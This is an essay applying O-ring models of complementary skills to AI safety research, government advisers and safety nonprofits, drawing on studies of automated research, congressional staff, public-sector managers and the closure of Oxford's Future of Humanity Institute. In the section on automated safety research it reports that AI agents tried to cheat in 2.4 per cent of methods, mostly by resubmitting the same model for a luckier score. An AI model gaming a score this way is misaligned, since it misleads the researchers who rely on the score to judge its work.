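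AI therefore does the step of excluding the cases, even though a person could do it at about half the cost. If a person did it, AI couldn't work through all three steps in one go, and someone would have to do or check the other steps separately. Demirer and colleagues also found that AI was more likely to do a step in a real workflow when it did the neighbouring steps. This fits their model, although a language model generated some of the task orders in their data.

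The calculation assumes that the person checking notices every failure. If she misses one failure in five, about 37 per cent of the results she accepts are wrong. In a long experiment, one wrong result that she accepts could invalidate everything that depends on it. The ability to check finished work then matters much more than the ability to do each step.

### Research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can do safety research when it has a clear measure of success. It covered ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, such as deception and revealing private information. For each problem, five AI agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, test them on a small AI model and share their results.

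The scoring rule resembled O-ring production. Chen and colleagues combined each method's scores on several tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. A method that closed half the gap to perfect performance on every test scored 0.5. One that closed three-quarters of the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero.

The best methods for all ten problems also improved performance on a test that the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to submit ideas. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

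The comparison favours the agents because they could try again, while people submitted ideas without seeing how well they worked. The best automated result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people should choose or build the tests, AI should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

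When researchers look for new ideas, the best attempt is the one that counts, so many attempts that each take little effort can make up for low quality. If each of 150 methods has only a 1 per cent chance of working, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will work. A person whose ideas work 20 per cent of the time has only a 20 per cent chance of success with a single attempt.

But the value of these attempts depends on the test. Suppose it passes every good method and 2 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 150 methods, it would pass about three bad ones and one or two good ones. Someone who could build a better test would then contribute more than someone who could suggest another method.

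Chen and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Sharing results seemed to help agents working on the same problem, who closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to perfect performance when they could read each other's findings and 17.1 per cent when they couldn't. That comparison used only one run with sharing and one without, so it's weak evidence about whether researchers should share more.

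### Research without a score

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a leading AI conference.

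The agents searched the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

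The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims when they should have changed the research design. So they lacked the skill of judging which criticisms were serious enough to justify starting again, which is part of what people in AI safety call research taste.

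Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They might have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the papers, with a different AI model, had similar problems, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. The two studies' results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

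Even experts may find some alignment research difficult to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A lab might then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Who checks the work?

When AI produces more, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

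The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. If these percentages apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its code changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure can miss hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code. A mistake in the company's customer-support software may also be much easier to discover than an error in an argument that an AI model is safe.

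Evidence from AI developers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted contributors differently, so it may partly reflect who uses AI. Review rates were lowest for contributors the study calls "fleet operators". In a fixed set of active projects, their rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to a median of 40 per cent.

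The people MATS Research interviewed in 2025 reported that senior engineers used AI tools much more effectively than juniors. Senior engineers recognised and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and created problems that someone had to fix later. Most technical organisations in the interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. The skills in shortest supply may therefore be choosing questions, designing tests, judging finished work, and teaching others to do all three.

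A strong person with these skills can oversee several projects that AI carries out, so labs may gain more by giving each such person a wide range of projects than by putting all of these people on the same project. But the number of projects each person can oversee depends on how long it takes to check each result properly. For the most dangerous mistakes, a second reviewer is still useful if she is likely to notice different things from the first.

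Labs also have to train future reviewers. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop research taste partly by running large numbers of experiments, work that labs are now handing to AI. *Workflows and Automation* argues that people may keep doing tasks a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the tasks that remain. A lab might therefore ask its junior researchers to run some experiments themselves, even when AI could run them faster.

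## Which model fits policy offices?

People in policy usually need someone else to act on their advice, so what a strong person adds depends on her office's power as well as her colleagues. Three kinds of office matter most. A legislator's or minister's office covers many subjects with a small staff, and may have only one adviser who understands AI. Technical government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test AI models and need specialists in several fields. Think tanks publish policy research and proposals that any office can use, but they can't make policy decisions.

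### The first adviser and the fifth

Suppose a minister's office receives a draft bill with a serious technical flaw. An adviser who knows about AI has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it, nobody else in the office would notice, and one warning is enough. A second such adviser helps only if the first misses the flaw.

A team that tests AI models has to choose which dangers to look for, design the tests, get the model to perform at its best, keep the test environment secure and interpret the results. Suppose that failure at any one of these tasks makes the result worthless, and that a specialist does her part well 90 per cent of the time and a generalist 50 per cent. The team starts with five generalists and replaces them with specialists one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each specialist adds to the chance of success.

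| New person | Minister's office | Testing team |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.0 | 2.5 |
| Second | 24.0 | 4.5 |
| Third | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 26.2 |

Five advisers should therefore work in five different offices, where they would catch three flaws on average. Together in one office, they would catch at most one. Five specialists, however, should work together, because one full team of specialists and four teams of generalists produce 0.72 successful tests in total, compared with 0.28 for five teams with one specialist each.

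A testing team can look like a poor investment while it is still hiring. The first three specialists raise its chance of success from 3 to 18 per cent, and the last two raise it from 18 to 59 per cent. A government that stopped hiring after the third because the results were disappointing would lose most of the benefit.

The case for giving every minister or legislator a first adviser assumes that they all have the same power. Suppose a committee chair can correct half of the flaws her advisers notice, but an ordinary member can correct only one in twenty. The ordinary member's first adviser raises the chance of a correction by 3 percentage points. The chair's second adviser adds 12 points and her third adds almost 5, so the chair should have three advisers before the ordinary member has one.

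Offices can also share a specialist. Suppose 20 offices each have one adviser, who receives 50 technical questions a year and can answer 70 per cent of them, leaving 300 unanswered across all the offices. If every office hired a second adviser who could answer 70 per cent of the rest, the 20 new advisers would answer 210. One specialist at a think tank or technical body who could answer 90 per cent would answer 270, provided she had the time and the advisers recognised what they didn't know. This is the earlier model of experts who help juniors, except that the juniors work for many different employers.

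Unlike a think tank's answers to individual questions, its published proposals are available to everyone, as published safety methods are, so the best attempt matters most. This gives strong analysts a reason to write a proposal together if their skills are complements. Waldinger's results for coauthors and department colleagues suggest that analysts writing separate papers have little reason to share an employer.

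### Experienced staff in Congress

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) examined how members of the US House of Representatives staffed their offices from 1994 to 2013. Members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs and the newest members.

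Chairs and new members of Congress seem to benefit from experienced staff for opposite reasons. Chairs' privileges let them make more use of good staff, so power and staff experience are complements. New members know little about Congress, and an experienced aide can supply the knowledge they lack, so the aide's experience substitutes for the member's own. An adviser choosing between offices could reasonably pick either a powerful member or a new one, but would probably add less for someone in between.

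Craig Volden, one of the researchers, concludes that legislators gain from very experienced individual aides and generally not from large staffs (Center for Effective Lawmaking, 2020). This supports finding one very good adviser before hiring several ordinary ones. But the Center also describes the result in terms of a staff's total years of experience. One aide with 20 years and five aides with four years each have the same total, so we can't tell from the total alone which is better.

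Effective legislators may also find it easier to attract experienced staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study that partly avoids this problem. After the 1994 elections, the new Republican majority abolished a set of organisations that let House members share staff. The study compared changes in the effectiveness of members who had led these organisations with changes among similar members of the same party who hadn't. It concludes that losing staff can make a lawmaker less effective. But the leaders also lost an organisation and a position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their aides' skill.

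Seniority mattered in another study, which followed aides who worked for more than one congressional office. LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter* reports that the researchers concluded that staff help to spread expertise and policy information among members, but found that shared junior staff had no effect on observable policymaking. An able newcomer to Congress may therefore have little influence in a junior post, even if she knows more about AI than anyone else in the office.

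### Seventy approvals

A policy usually has to pass through many offices, and a refusal by one can stop it. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) traced what happened to a programme of the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, in Oakland, California. They blamed its disappointing results mainly on what they called "the complexity of joint action". *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, explains that many participants had to give approvals and then keep to their agreements.

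Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 approvals that the programme needed, which makes it a case of O-ring production with offices in place of workers. If each approval has a 99 per cent chance of being granted and they are independent, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the programme will almost certainly fail.

In this model, one strong official can do little for a policy that many other offices are likely to block. Suppose she raises her own office's chance of approval from 80 to 99 per cent. If the other 69 approvals each have a 99 per cent chance, the policy's chance of success rises from 40 to 49 per cent. If they each have a 90 per cent chance, the policy's chance of success rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

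Under this model, it is therefore better to cluster strong people around one policy, even if they work for different employers. Suppose two bills each need approval from two offices, and each office has a 50 per cent chance of approving. Two advisers can each raise one office's chance to 90 per cent. As in the first example of four people in two teams, an average of 1.06 bills pass if both advisers work on the same bill, compared with 0.90 if they work on different ones. Here, though, the advisers are in separate offices, so an organisation that places one adviser in each office could still put several of them in offices that handle the same bill.

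Bowen replied in 1982 that implementation is less hopeless than this arithmetic suggests. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) explains that Bowen relaxed the assumption that approvals are independent. Officials can also ask again after a refusal, combine several approvals into one package, use early agreements to encourage later ones, or reduce a policy to the parts that need fewer approvals.

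The effect of asking again is surprisingly large. The table assumes 70 approvals and up to three independent attempts at each.

| Chance of approval per attempt | One attempt each | Up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% |
| 80% | About 1 in 6 million | 57% |

Bundling approvals also helps. If officials combine the 70 approvals into seven packages, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all seven pass is 21 per cent with one attempt at each and 95 per cent with up to three. If every office follows the same minister's lead, so that they all approve or all refuse, the chance is 80 per cent.

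Several attempts at the same approval are substitutes, because one success is enough. An ordinary negotiator with an 80 per cent chance on each of three attempts succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than an excellent one with a 99 per cent chance on a single attempt. Approvals from different offices are still complements, but there is less need for an outstanding person in each office if ordinary people can keep trying. Repeated attempts help less if an office refuses on principle, because it will probably refuse again.

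Neither calculation measures how often real policies succeed. Alexander reviewed the evidence and found no empirical basis for the probabilities, and found that the apparent proof depended on the model's assumptions. For a particular policy, the useful questions are how many offices can actually stop it and whether they can do so only once.

### Better managers in larger offices

There are better measurements of routine government work, although it is less like advising on AI. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) studied Italy's social security agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits. Her data cover 851 managers and 494 offices from 2011 to 2017. She measured productivity by the claims each office processed per worker, giving complex claims more weight.

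Managers moved between offices, partly because an anti-corruption law required those in main offices to rotate every five years. Fenizia could therefore compare the same office under different managers, and compare how each of the 207 managers who ran more than one office did in different offices. Replacing a manager with one who was one standard deviation better raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent. Differences between managers explained about 9 per cent of the variation in productivity, and lasting differences between offices explained about 29 per cent.

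Her model adds a manager's effect to an office's effect on a logarithmic scale:

ln(output per worker) = office effect + manager effect + effects of timing and chance

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities, so a good manager raises output by the same percentage in every office, which is a larger amount where output is already high. In an average quarter, a main office processed claims worth about 29,200 standard hours of work, and a local branch about 4,300. If staffing stays the same, a manager who raises productivity by 10 per cent adds about 2,900 hours' worth of claims in the main office and 430 in the branch.

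The agency's best managers tended to work in its least productive offices, perhaps because it wanted to reduce differences between offices. Fenizia calculated how much output would rise if the agency assigned its managers differently.

| Change | Estimated rise in output |
|---|---|
| Move the best managers to the largest and most productive offices | At least 6.9% |
| Replace the worst fifth of managers with average ones | 2.9% |
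| Do both | At least 7.4% |
| Assign managers at random | 2.0% |

Moving the existing managers would thus do more than replacing the worst ones. The estimated gain from moving them is a minimum because Fenizia allowed managers to swap only within groups of offices linked by past moves. She found little sign that particular managers suited particular offices, since adding a separate effect for each pairing hardly improved the model's fit. But she noted that her data gave her limited power to detect whether managers had larger effects in some offices than in others.

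These figures are calculated, not observed in an actual reassignment, and they assume that each office's workforce stays fixed. That assumption is doubtful because better managers raised productivity mostly by producing similar output with fewer people. Six quarters after a change of manager, a 10 per cent rise in managerial talent had raised output by 1.7 per cent, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while staffing had fallen by 4.9 per cent. Older workers retired, possibly because new managers reassigned these workers' more prestigious tasks to more productive juniors. The agency's output might therefore rise by much less than 6.9 per cent unless it replaced those who left.

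Fenizia (2024), in *Regional Differences in Public-Sector Productivity and Managerial Talent*, adds that sending managers to more productive offices would increase overall inequality between offices. That need not harm claimants in Italy, because offices can transfer claims electronically at almost no cost. Ministries can't exchange work so easily. If the health ministry gives good advice on AI and the defence ministry gives bad advice, the health ministry can't simply take over the defence ministry's decisions.

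### When the aim is to reduce costs

Russian procurement officials buy goods for schools, hospitals, ministries and other public bodies. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) used data on 16 million purchases to measure how much these officials affect prices. They compared purchases of the same kind of item, which they identified from the text of the contracts. Officials and the organisations they bought for together explained 39 per cent of the variation in prices, and each accounted for about half of that.

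Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials. Best and colleagues observed 65,000 cases of an organisation changing officials. Prices fell by 18 per cent on average when an organisation went from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, and rose by a similar amount when it went the other way. If organisations had been choosing officials who suited them especially well, the gains should have been larger than the losses, so the similar size of the two changes suggests that such matches were not important.

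This model also adds effects on a logarithmic scale, but it can favour mixing because the aim is to reduce the total. Suppose that with a weak official, one organisation pays $100 for an item and a less effective one pays $120. A strong official who lowers prices by 18 per cent would save $18 per item at the first and $21.60 at the second. She should go to the less effective organisation unless the better one buys at least a fifth more.

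The same reasoning applies to preventing harm. If serious mistakes are equally harmful in two offices, an adviser who halves the chance of one prevents more harm in an office where that chance is 20 per cent than in one where it is 4 per cent. The case for the riskier office is even stronger when the worst office sets the outcome for everyone. So the advice to send good people to the best offices, which follows from Fenizia's model of output, can be wrong for an adviser whose main job is to prevent errors.

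Rules can sometimes substitute for skill. Under one Russian policy, a winning bidder who offered foreign-made goods received only 85 per cent of the bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this saved 12 per cent when the least effective quarter of officials ran the auctions, but only 0.7 per cent when the most effective quarter did. They argue that weak officials discourage firms from bidding, and that the policy encouraged more local firms to take part. A government short of AI experts might likewise write simpler rules for ordinary officials to apply, and keep its experts for cases the rules don't cover.

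### Placing advisers and building an institute

Placement fellowships spread people with technical knowledge across policy offices. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places its fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The UK's AI Security Institute has instead gathered technical specialists, including people who had worked at leading AI companies, in one government body.

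Fellowships fit the example of the first adviser, but the evidence from Congress doesn't apply to them directly, because it concerns experience of legislative work, which a newly arrived technologist doesn't have. The House study suggests that experienced aides help by dealing with interested groups, negotiating details and using the House's procedures well. A new fellow may need a colleague who can do these things.

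Suppose an amendment succeeds only if it is technically sound and someone steers it through Congress. A fellow raises the chance that it is sound from 50 to 90 per cent. An experienced aide has a 60 per cent chance of getting it through, and an inexperienced one 20 per cent. The fellow therefore raises the amendment's chance of success by 24 percentage points if she works with the experienced aide, and by 8 if she works with the inexperienced one. An office with no AI expert is still a good place for her, especially if it has an experienced aide.

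Short placements also reduce productive time if each fellow spends months learning the job. If that takes four months, three fellows who each stay a year provide 24 productive months over three years, while one who stays for all three years provides 32. Volden and Wiseman say that gaps in expertise in Congress often result from high staff turnover. They recommend asking whether a training programme builds general skills, useful in many jobs, or skills specific to Congress, because this affects whether staff want to take part. Many employers value technical knowledge of AI, so a fellow may easily find a better-paid job elsewhere. In an article for The Hill, Volden and Wiseman also suggest that spending money to keep senior staff may improve lawmaking more than hiring more staff or raising everyone's pay.

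For the UK institute, the case for concentration depends on whether its tests are hard enough to need several specialists at once. Some are easy enough for a single researcher, who can run a published test on a new model while others run different tests separately. The O-ring argument applies to difficult tests in which a poor design, a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities or an insecure environment would ruin the result.

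An institute's findings also have to reach someone who can act on them, so the two practices can support each other. Suppose a testing team produces a sound result 59 per cent of the time, as in the first table, and the minister's office has a 50 per cent chance of understanding and using it. The overall chance of success is about 30 per cent. An adviser who raised the office's chance to 80 per cent would increase the overall chance to 47 per cent. If she instead joined the testing team and raised the quality of one task from 90 to 95 per cent, the overall chance would be only 31 per cent. Once the institute has a complete team, the next strong person may do more good in the office that receives its reports.

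Neither fellowships nor institutes have shown that their way of grouping people works better than the alternative. A fellowship can count the people it has placed and the bills they worked on, but their offices might have produced similar bills without them. An institute's counts of models tested and dangers found have the same limitation, because a company or a smaller team might have found the same dangers.

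The fellowship and the institute could both get better evidence. When several similar offices want the same fellow, the fellowship could choose between them by lottery and later compare the winning office's work with the others'. The institute could ask a developer for a mix of harmless models and models with known dangerous abilities, then see which of those abilities teams of different sizes and skills find. If two specialists found nearly as many as five, the government could send the other three to ministers' offices without weakening its testing much.

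## Which model fits AI safety nonprofits?

Some AI safety nonprofits are very small. BlueDot Impact runs its courses with seven people, and Kairos, which supports university groups, had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In a team that small, one person may do all the fundraising or run the whole programme, and nobody can easily take over if she leaves. This makes the O-ring model plausible, because a failure in one function can undermine the work of everyone else.

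Suppose a training programme depends on five functions: choosing participants, finding mentors, running the sessions, raising money and keeping the accounts. Each staff member has a 5 per cent chance of leaving or falling ill during the months that matter. The table shows the chance that the programme can still cover every function.

| Staff | Chance that someone covers every function |
|---|---|
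| Five people, one for each function | 77% |
| The same five and one generalist | 97% |
| Ten people, two for each function | 99% |

The generalist can fill any single gap, unless she is away too. She gives the programme most of the protection that five extra specialists would, so a small organisation has good reason to hire a generalist. The calculation assumes that she does each job well enough and that people leave independently of one another. But if the programme lost its only grant, everyone might leave at once.

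Small size makes a function fragile, but it can also limit what an exceptional person adds. Like a good manager in Italy's social security agency, an operator who makes every colleague more productive adds less in a small organisation than in a large one. Training programmes reach more people relative to their staff numbers. A programme manager who raises what each of 30 participants gains from 80 to 90 per cent of the possible benefit adds as much as three more participants who gain all of it. A small training programme may therefore be a better place for an outstanding manager than a research group with the same number of staff.

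### Hard and soft operations

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* divides operations into "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops includes finance, law and human resources, and experienced professionals can usually do it without knowing much about AI safety. Soft ops includes programme management, talent management and generalist jobs. Topaz and colleagues think these jobs require commitment to the mission and enough knowledge of the field to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. They wrote the article to announce a three-month residency for generalists, run by Kairos and Constellation, so they have an interest in showing that generalists are special and scarce.

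The division is still useful for deciding where a nonprofit needs exceptional skill. In a review of senior jobs at growing organisations, 80,000 Hours says that chief operating officers in small teams may lead hiring or run events, but almost always delegate payroll and taxes to staff or outside consultants. It says well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems, usually require less knowledge of AI safety.

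| Work | Kind | What a nonprofit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll, tax and bookkeeping | Hard | A competent professional, often from outside |
| Contracts and employment law | Hard | A competent professional, and a specialist for rare disputes |
| HR and IT systems | Hard | Competence, with some guidance on the organisation's needs |
| Choosing and supporting fellows | Soft | Good judgement of people and knowledge of the field |
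| Recruiting staff | Soft | A close understanding of the organisation's work |
| Chief operating officer or chief of staff | Soft | Someone who can make decisions on the leaders' behalf |

A function can be essential without needing an exceptional person. Suppose an ordinary accountant has a skill of 0.99 and an outstanding one 0.999. If skills multiply, hiring the outstanding accountant raises the organisation's output by about 0.9 per cent. If an ordinary applicant would run a fellowship with a skill of 0.6 and a strong one with a skill of 0.9, hiring the strong applicant raises output by 50 per cent. The organisation should search hardest for a programme manager because the candidates for that job differ more in skill, even though a dull workshop couldn't close the organisation as unpaid taxes could.

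Accounting therefore differs from work in Jones's foolproof sector, where several mediocre workers can replace one good one. Bad accounting can ruin an organization no matter how many people do it, but plenty of ordinary professionals do it well.

Small organisations often combine both kinds of operations in one job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that almost every operations post in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while larger organisations have many posts, such as finance, that don't. A nonprofit with too little bookkeeping for a full-time job may want its bookkeeper to organise events and help with hiring too. If it outsources the bookkeeping, it can fill the rest of the job without requiring knowledge of accounts.

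### How scarce are managers and operators?

80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys, AI safety organisations found senior management and operations jobs, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations, the hardest to fill. 80,000 Hours ran one of the surveys, apparently the one described in its *Survey results* (2025), which covered 38 people running organisations. A grantmaker ran the other, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give that survey's sample.

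*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found senior operators especially scarce, based on unpublished data and five interviews with senior operations professionals. Its author had been around the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a lot. Topaz and colleagues drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. These samples are small and may overlap, because the field has few senior leaders. The findings are consistent about which posts employers struggle to fill, but they don't measure how much an additional operator would achieve compared with an additional researcher.

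The evidence about leaders of organisations is weaker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on whether the field has too few leaders or founders. Outsiders might not notice a shortage, because when an organisation can't find a new leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty.

Topaz and colleagues blame the shortage partly on research fellowships, which they say tend to turn people who are open to several careers into researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants and select strongly for research skills. If management ability were unrelated to research ability, such a fellowship would reject about 97 of every 100 excellent managers who applied. Leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey recommended BlueDot's courses most often, but most of the other programmes on the list of top recommendations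 are research or policy fellowships.

The fellowships can't be the whole explanation, because posts outside research often attract hundreds of applicants. Topaz and colleagues say that typically zero to five of them meet the core requirements. One reason may be that employers want several uncommon qualities at once. Suppose one applicant in ten has run a team, one in ten knows AI safety well, one in ten reasons in the way the employer wants, and these qualities are unrelated. Among 300 applicants, an average of 0.3 would have all three. If the employer could teach new staff about AI safety, an average of three would be suitable.

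The value of hiring outsiders depends on how long that teaching takes. Several people interviewed for another inquiry into the shortage thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. 80,000 Hours says many organisations have therefore chosen to train and promote junior staff. These views may suit different posts, since someone who runs conferences can probably learn what she needs more quickly than someone who decides how an organisation should respond to faster progress in AI.

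Employers may also be searching too narrowly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed fieldbuilders for decades. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't mention fieldbuilding. If so, a good recruiter could relieve some of the shortage without training anyone.

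A shortage of managers can also prevent nonprofits from hiring for other roles. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), Conor Barnes, who manages the organisation's job board, pointed out that a field may need more people even if its organisations don't have enough management capacity to absorb them. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year. Suppose its existing managers are fully occupied and each new manager can supervise seven people. Its 40 recruits would then need to include five managers to supervise the other 35. If it finds only three managers, it can hire only 21 other people, and the remaining 14 posts stay empty.

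### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a strong group of researchers and plenty of money, but it closed after years of administrative conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and AI safety and governance became two of its main subjects. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that he often failed to reach his office because colleagues drew him into conversations about research. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

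In 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI never spent a large part of it. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and its later hiring freezes. He also reports that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails.

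The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The next year, FHI's largest team left to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

The university has said little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford Times quotes him describing the closure as "a death by bureaucracy". The detailed accounts come mostly from FHI's side, since Sandberg worked there, Ough spoke mainly to former staff, and the faculty's chair declined to comment.

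### Could a strong administrator have saved it?

FHI already had very capable administrators. Bostrom praised one who had a Yale law degree and began by volunteering for the most junior office tasks. Another, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

The best evidence that an administrator could improve relations comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who arrived at FHI in 2011. He later recalled that FHI's staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to explain FHI's plans, and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed the right procedure or informed the right person. The head of administration then often worked overtime to help FHI, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem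 for a researcher's wife.

Ó hÉigeartaigh believed that FHI harmed itself badly by being uncooperative about matters that had little to do with its intellectual freedom. But he left, with Bostrom's encouragement, to run a similar institute at Cambridge. He also thought such meetings would not have worked in FHI's later years, when the conflict was entrenched.

Sandberg, too, puts part of the blame on FHI: "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality." He says FHI misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages and needed people who could translate between the two cultures. It also failed to replace its informal structure smoothly as it grew.

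An administrator could do only part of this without the director's support. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. Ough also describes how much depended on Bostrom. In 2023 the university suspended him while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, and no one else at FHI had the authority to act in his place. His staff wanted to know where FHI stood, but the university reportedly refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director.

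The investigation accepted that Bostrom's apology was sincere, and he says the university told him the email played no part in the closure. Either way, the email can't have started the conflict. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion, someone consulted in a review of FHI's place at Oxford said relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which outlasted FHI. The institute studied large questions too, but did more conventional academic work. Better paperwork would not have changed the difference between what FHI and the faculty valued. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

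In an O-ring model, an administrator's value depends on the other people involved. Suppose FHI could stay at Oxford only if its administrator, its director and the faculty each did their part, and each had a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The overall chance would be 12.5 per cent. An excellent administrator who did her part 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 22.5 per cent, and an equally reliable director would raise it further, to 40.5 per cent. But if the faculty had only a 10 per cent chance of doing their part, the overall chance would be about 8 per cent, even with that administrator and director.

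So a strong administrator might have saved FHI if she had taken charge of its relationship with Oxford in the mid-2010s, with Bostrom's full support. By 2020 she could probably have helped FHI more by arranging its departure from the university. If the university really lacked the capacity to manage FHI, no FHI employee could have supplied it without the university's cooperation. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford, but they valued their association with it.

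### Sponsors and shared staff

A new nonprofit can avoid much of the administrative work through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives the project's grants, employs its staff and keeps its accounts, usually for a share of the project's income. Suppose the sponsor charges 8 per cent, and doing the same work itself would cost the project $120,000 a year at any size. Sponsorship is then cheaper until the project's annual income reaches $1.5 million.

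Oxford played a similar role for FHI, which shows that a sponsor's rules can hurt a project much more than its fee does. In the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researchers forecast the spread of the disease, and philanthropists offered to fund an expansion. FHI would have used the money partly to hire outside software engineers, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. A project that needs to move quickly should therefore ask how long a sponsor takes to pay a grant or approve a new employee. It should also agree in advance how it could leave with its staff and money.

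Several nonprofits can also share operations staff, which works better for hard operations, such as accounting, than for soft ones, such as programme management. Suppose an accountant needs an hour a week to keep up with each organisation she serves. If she works for four, she has 36 hours of a 40-hour week left for their accounts. A programme manager might need eight hours a week to follow each organisation's plans and get to know its people. If she works for one organisation, she has 32 hours left for running programmes, but if four share her, she has only eight, or two for each. All four might also need her most at the same time, for example when their summer fellowships begin.

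Sharing a building is easier, but each organisation must still follow its parent institution's rules. In 2021 FHI, which was part of Oxford, moved into offices alongside several nonprofits with similar aims. Oxford did not allow its employees to use the building's nap room.

### Mergers and founding pairs

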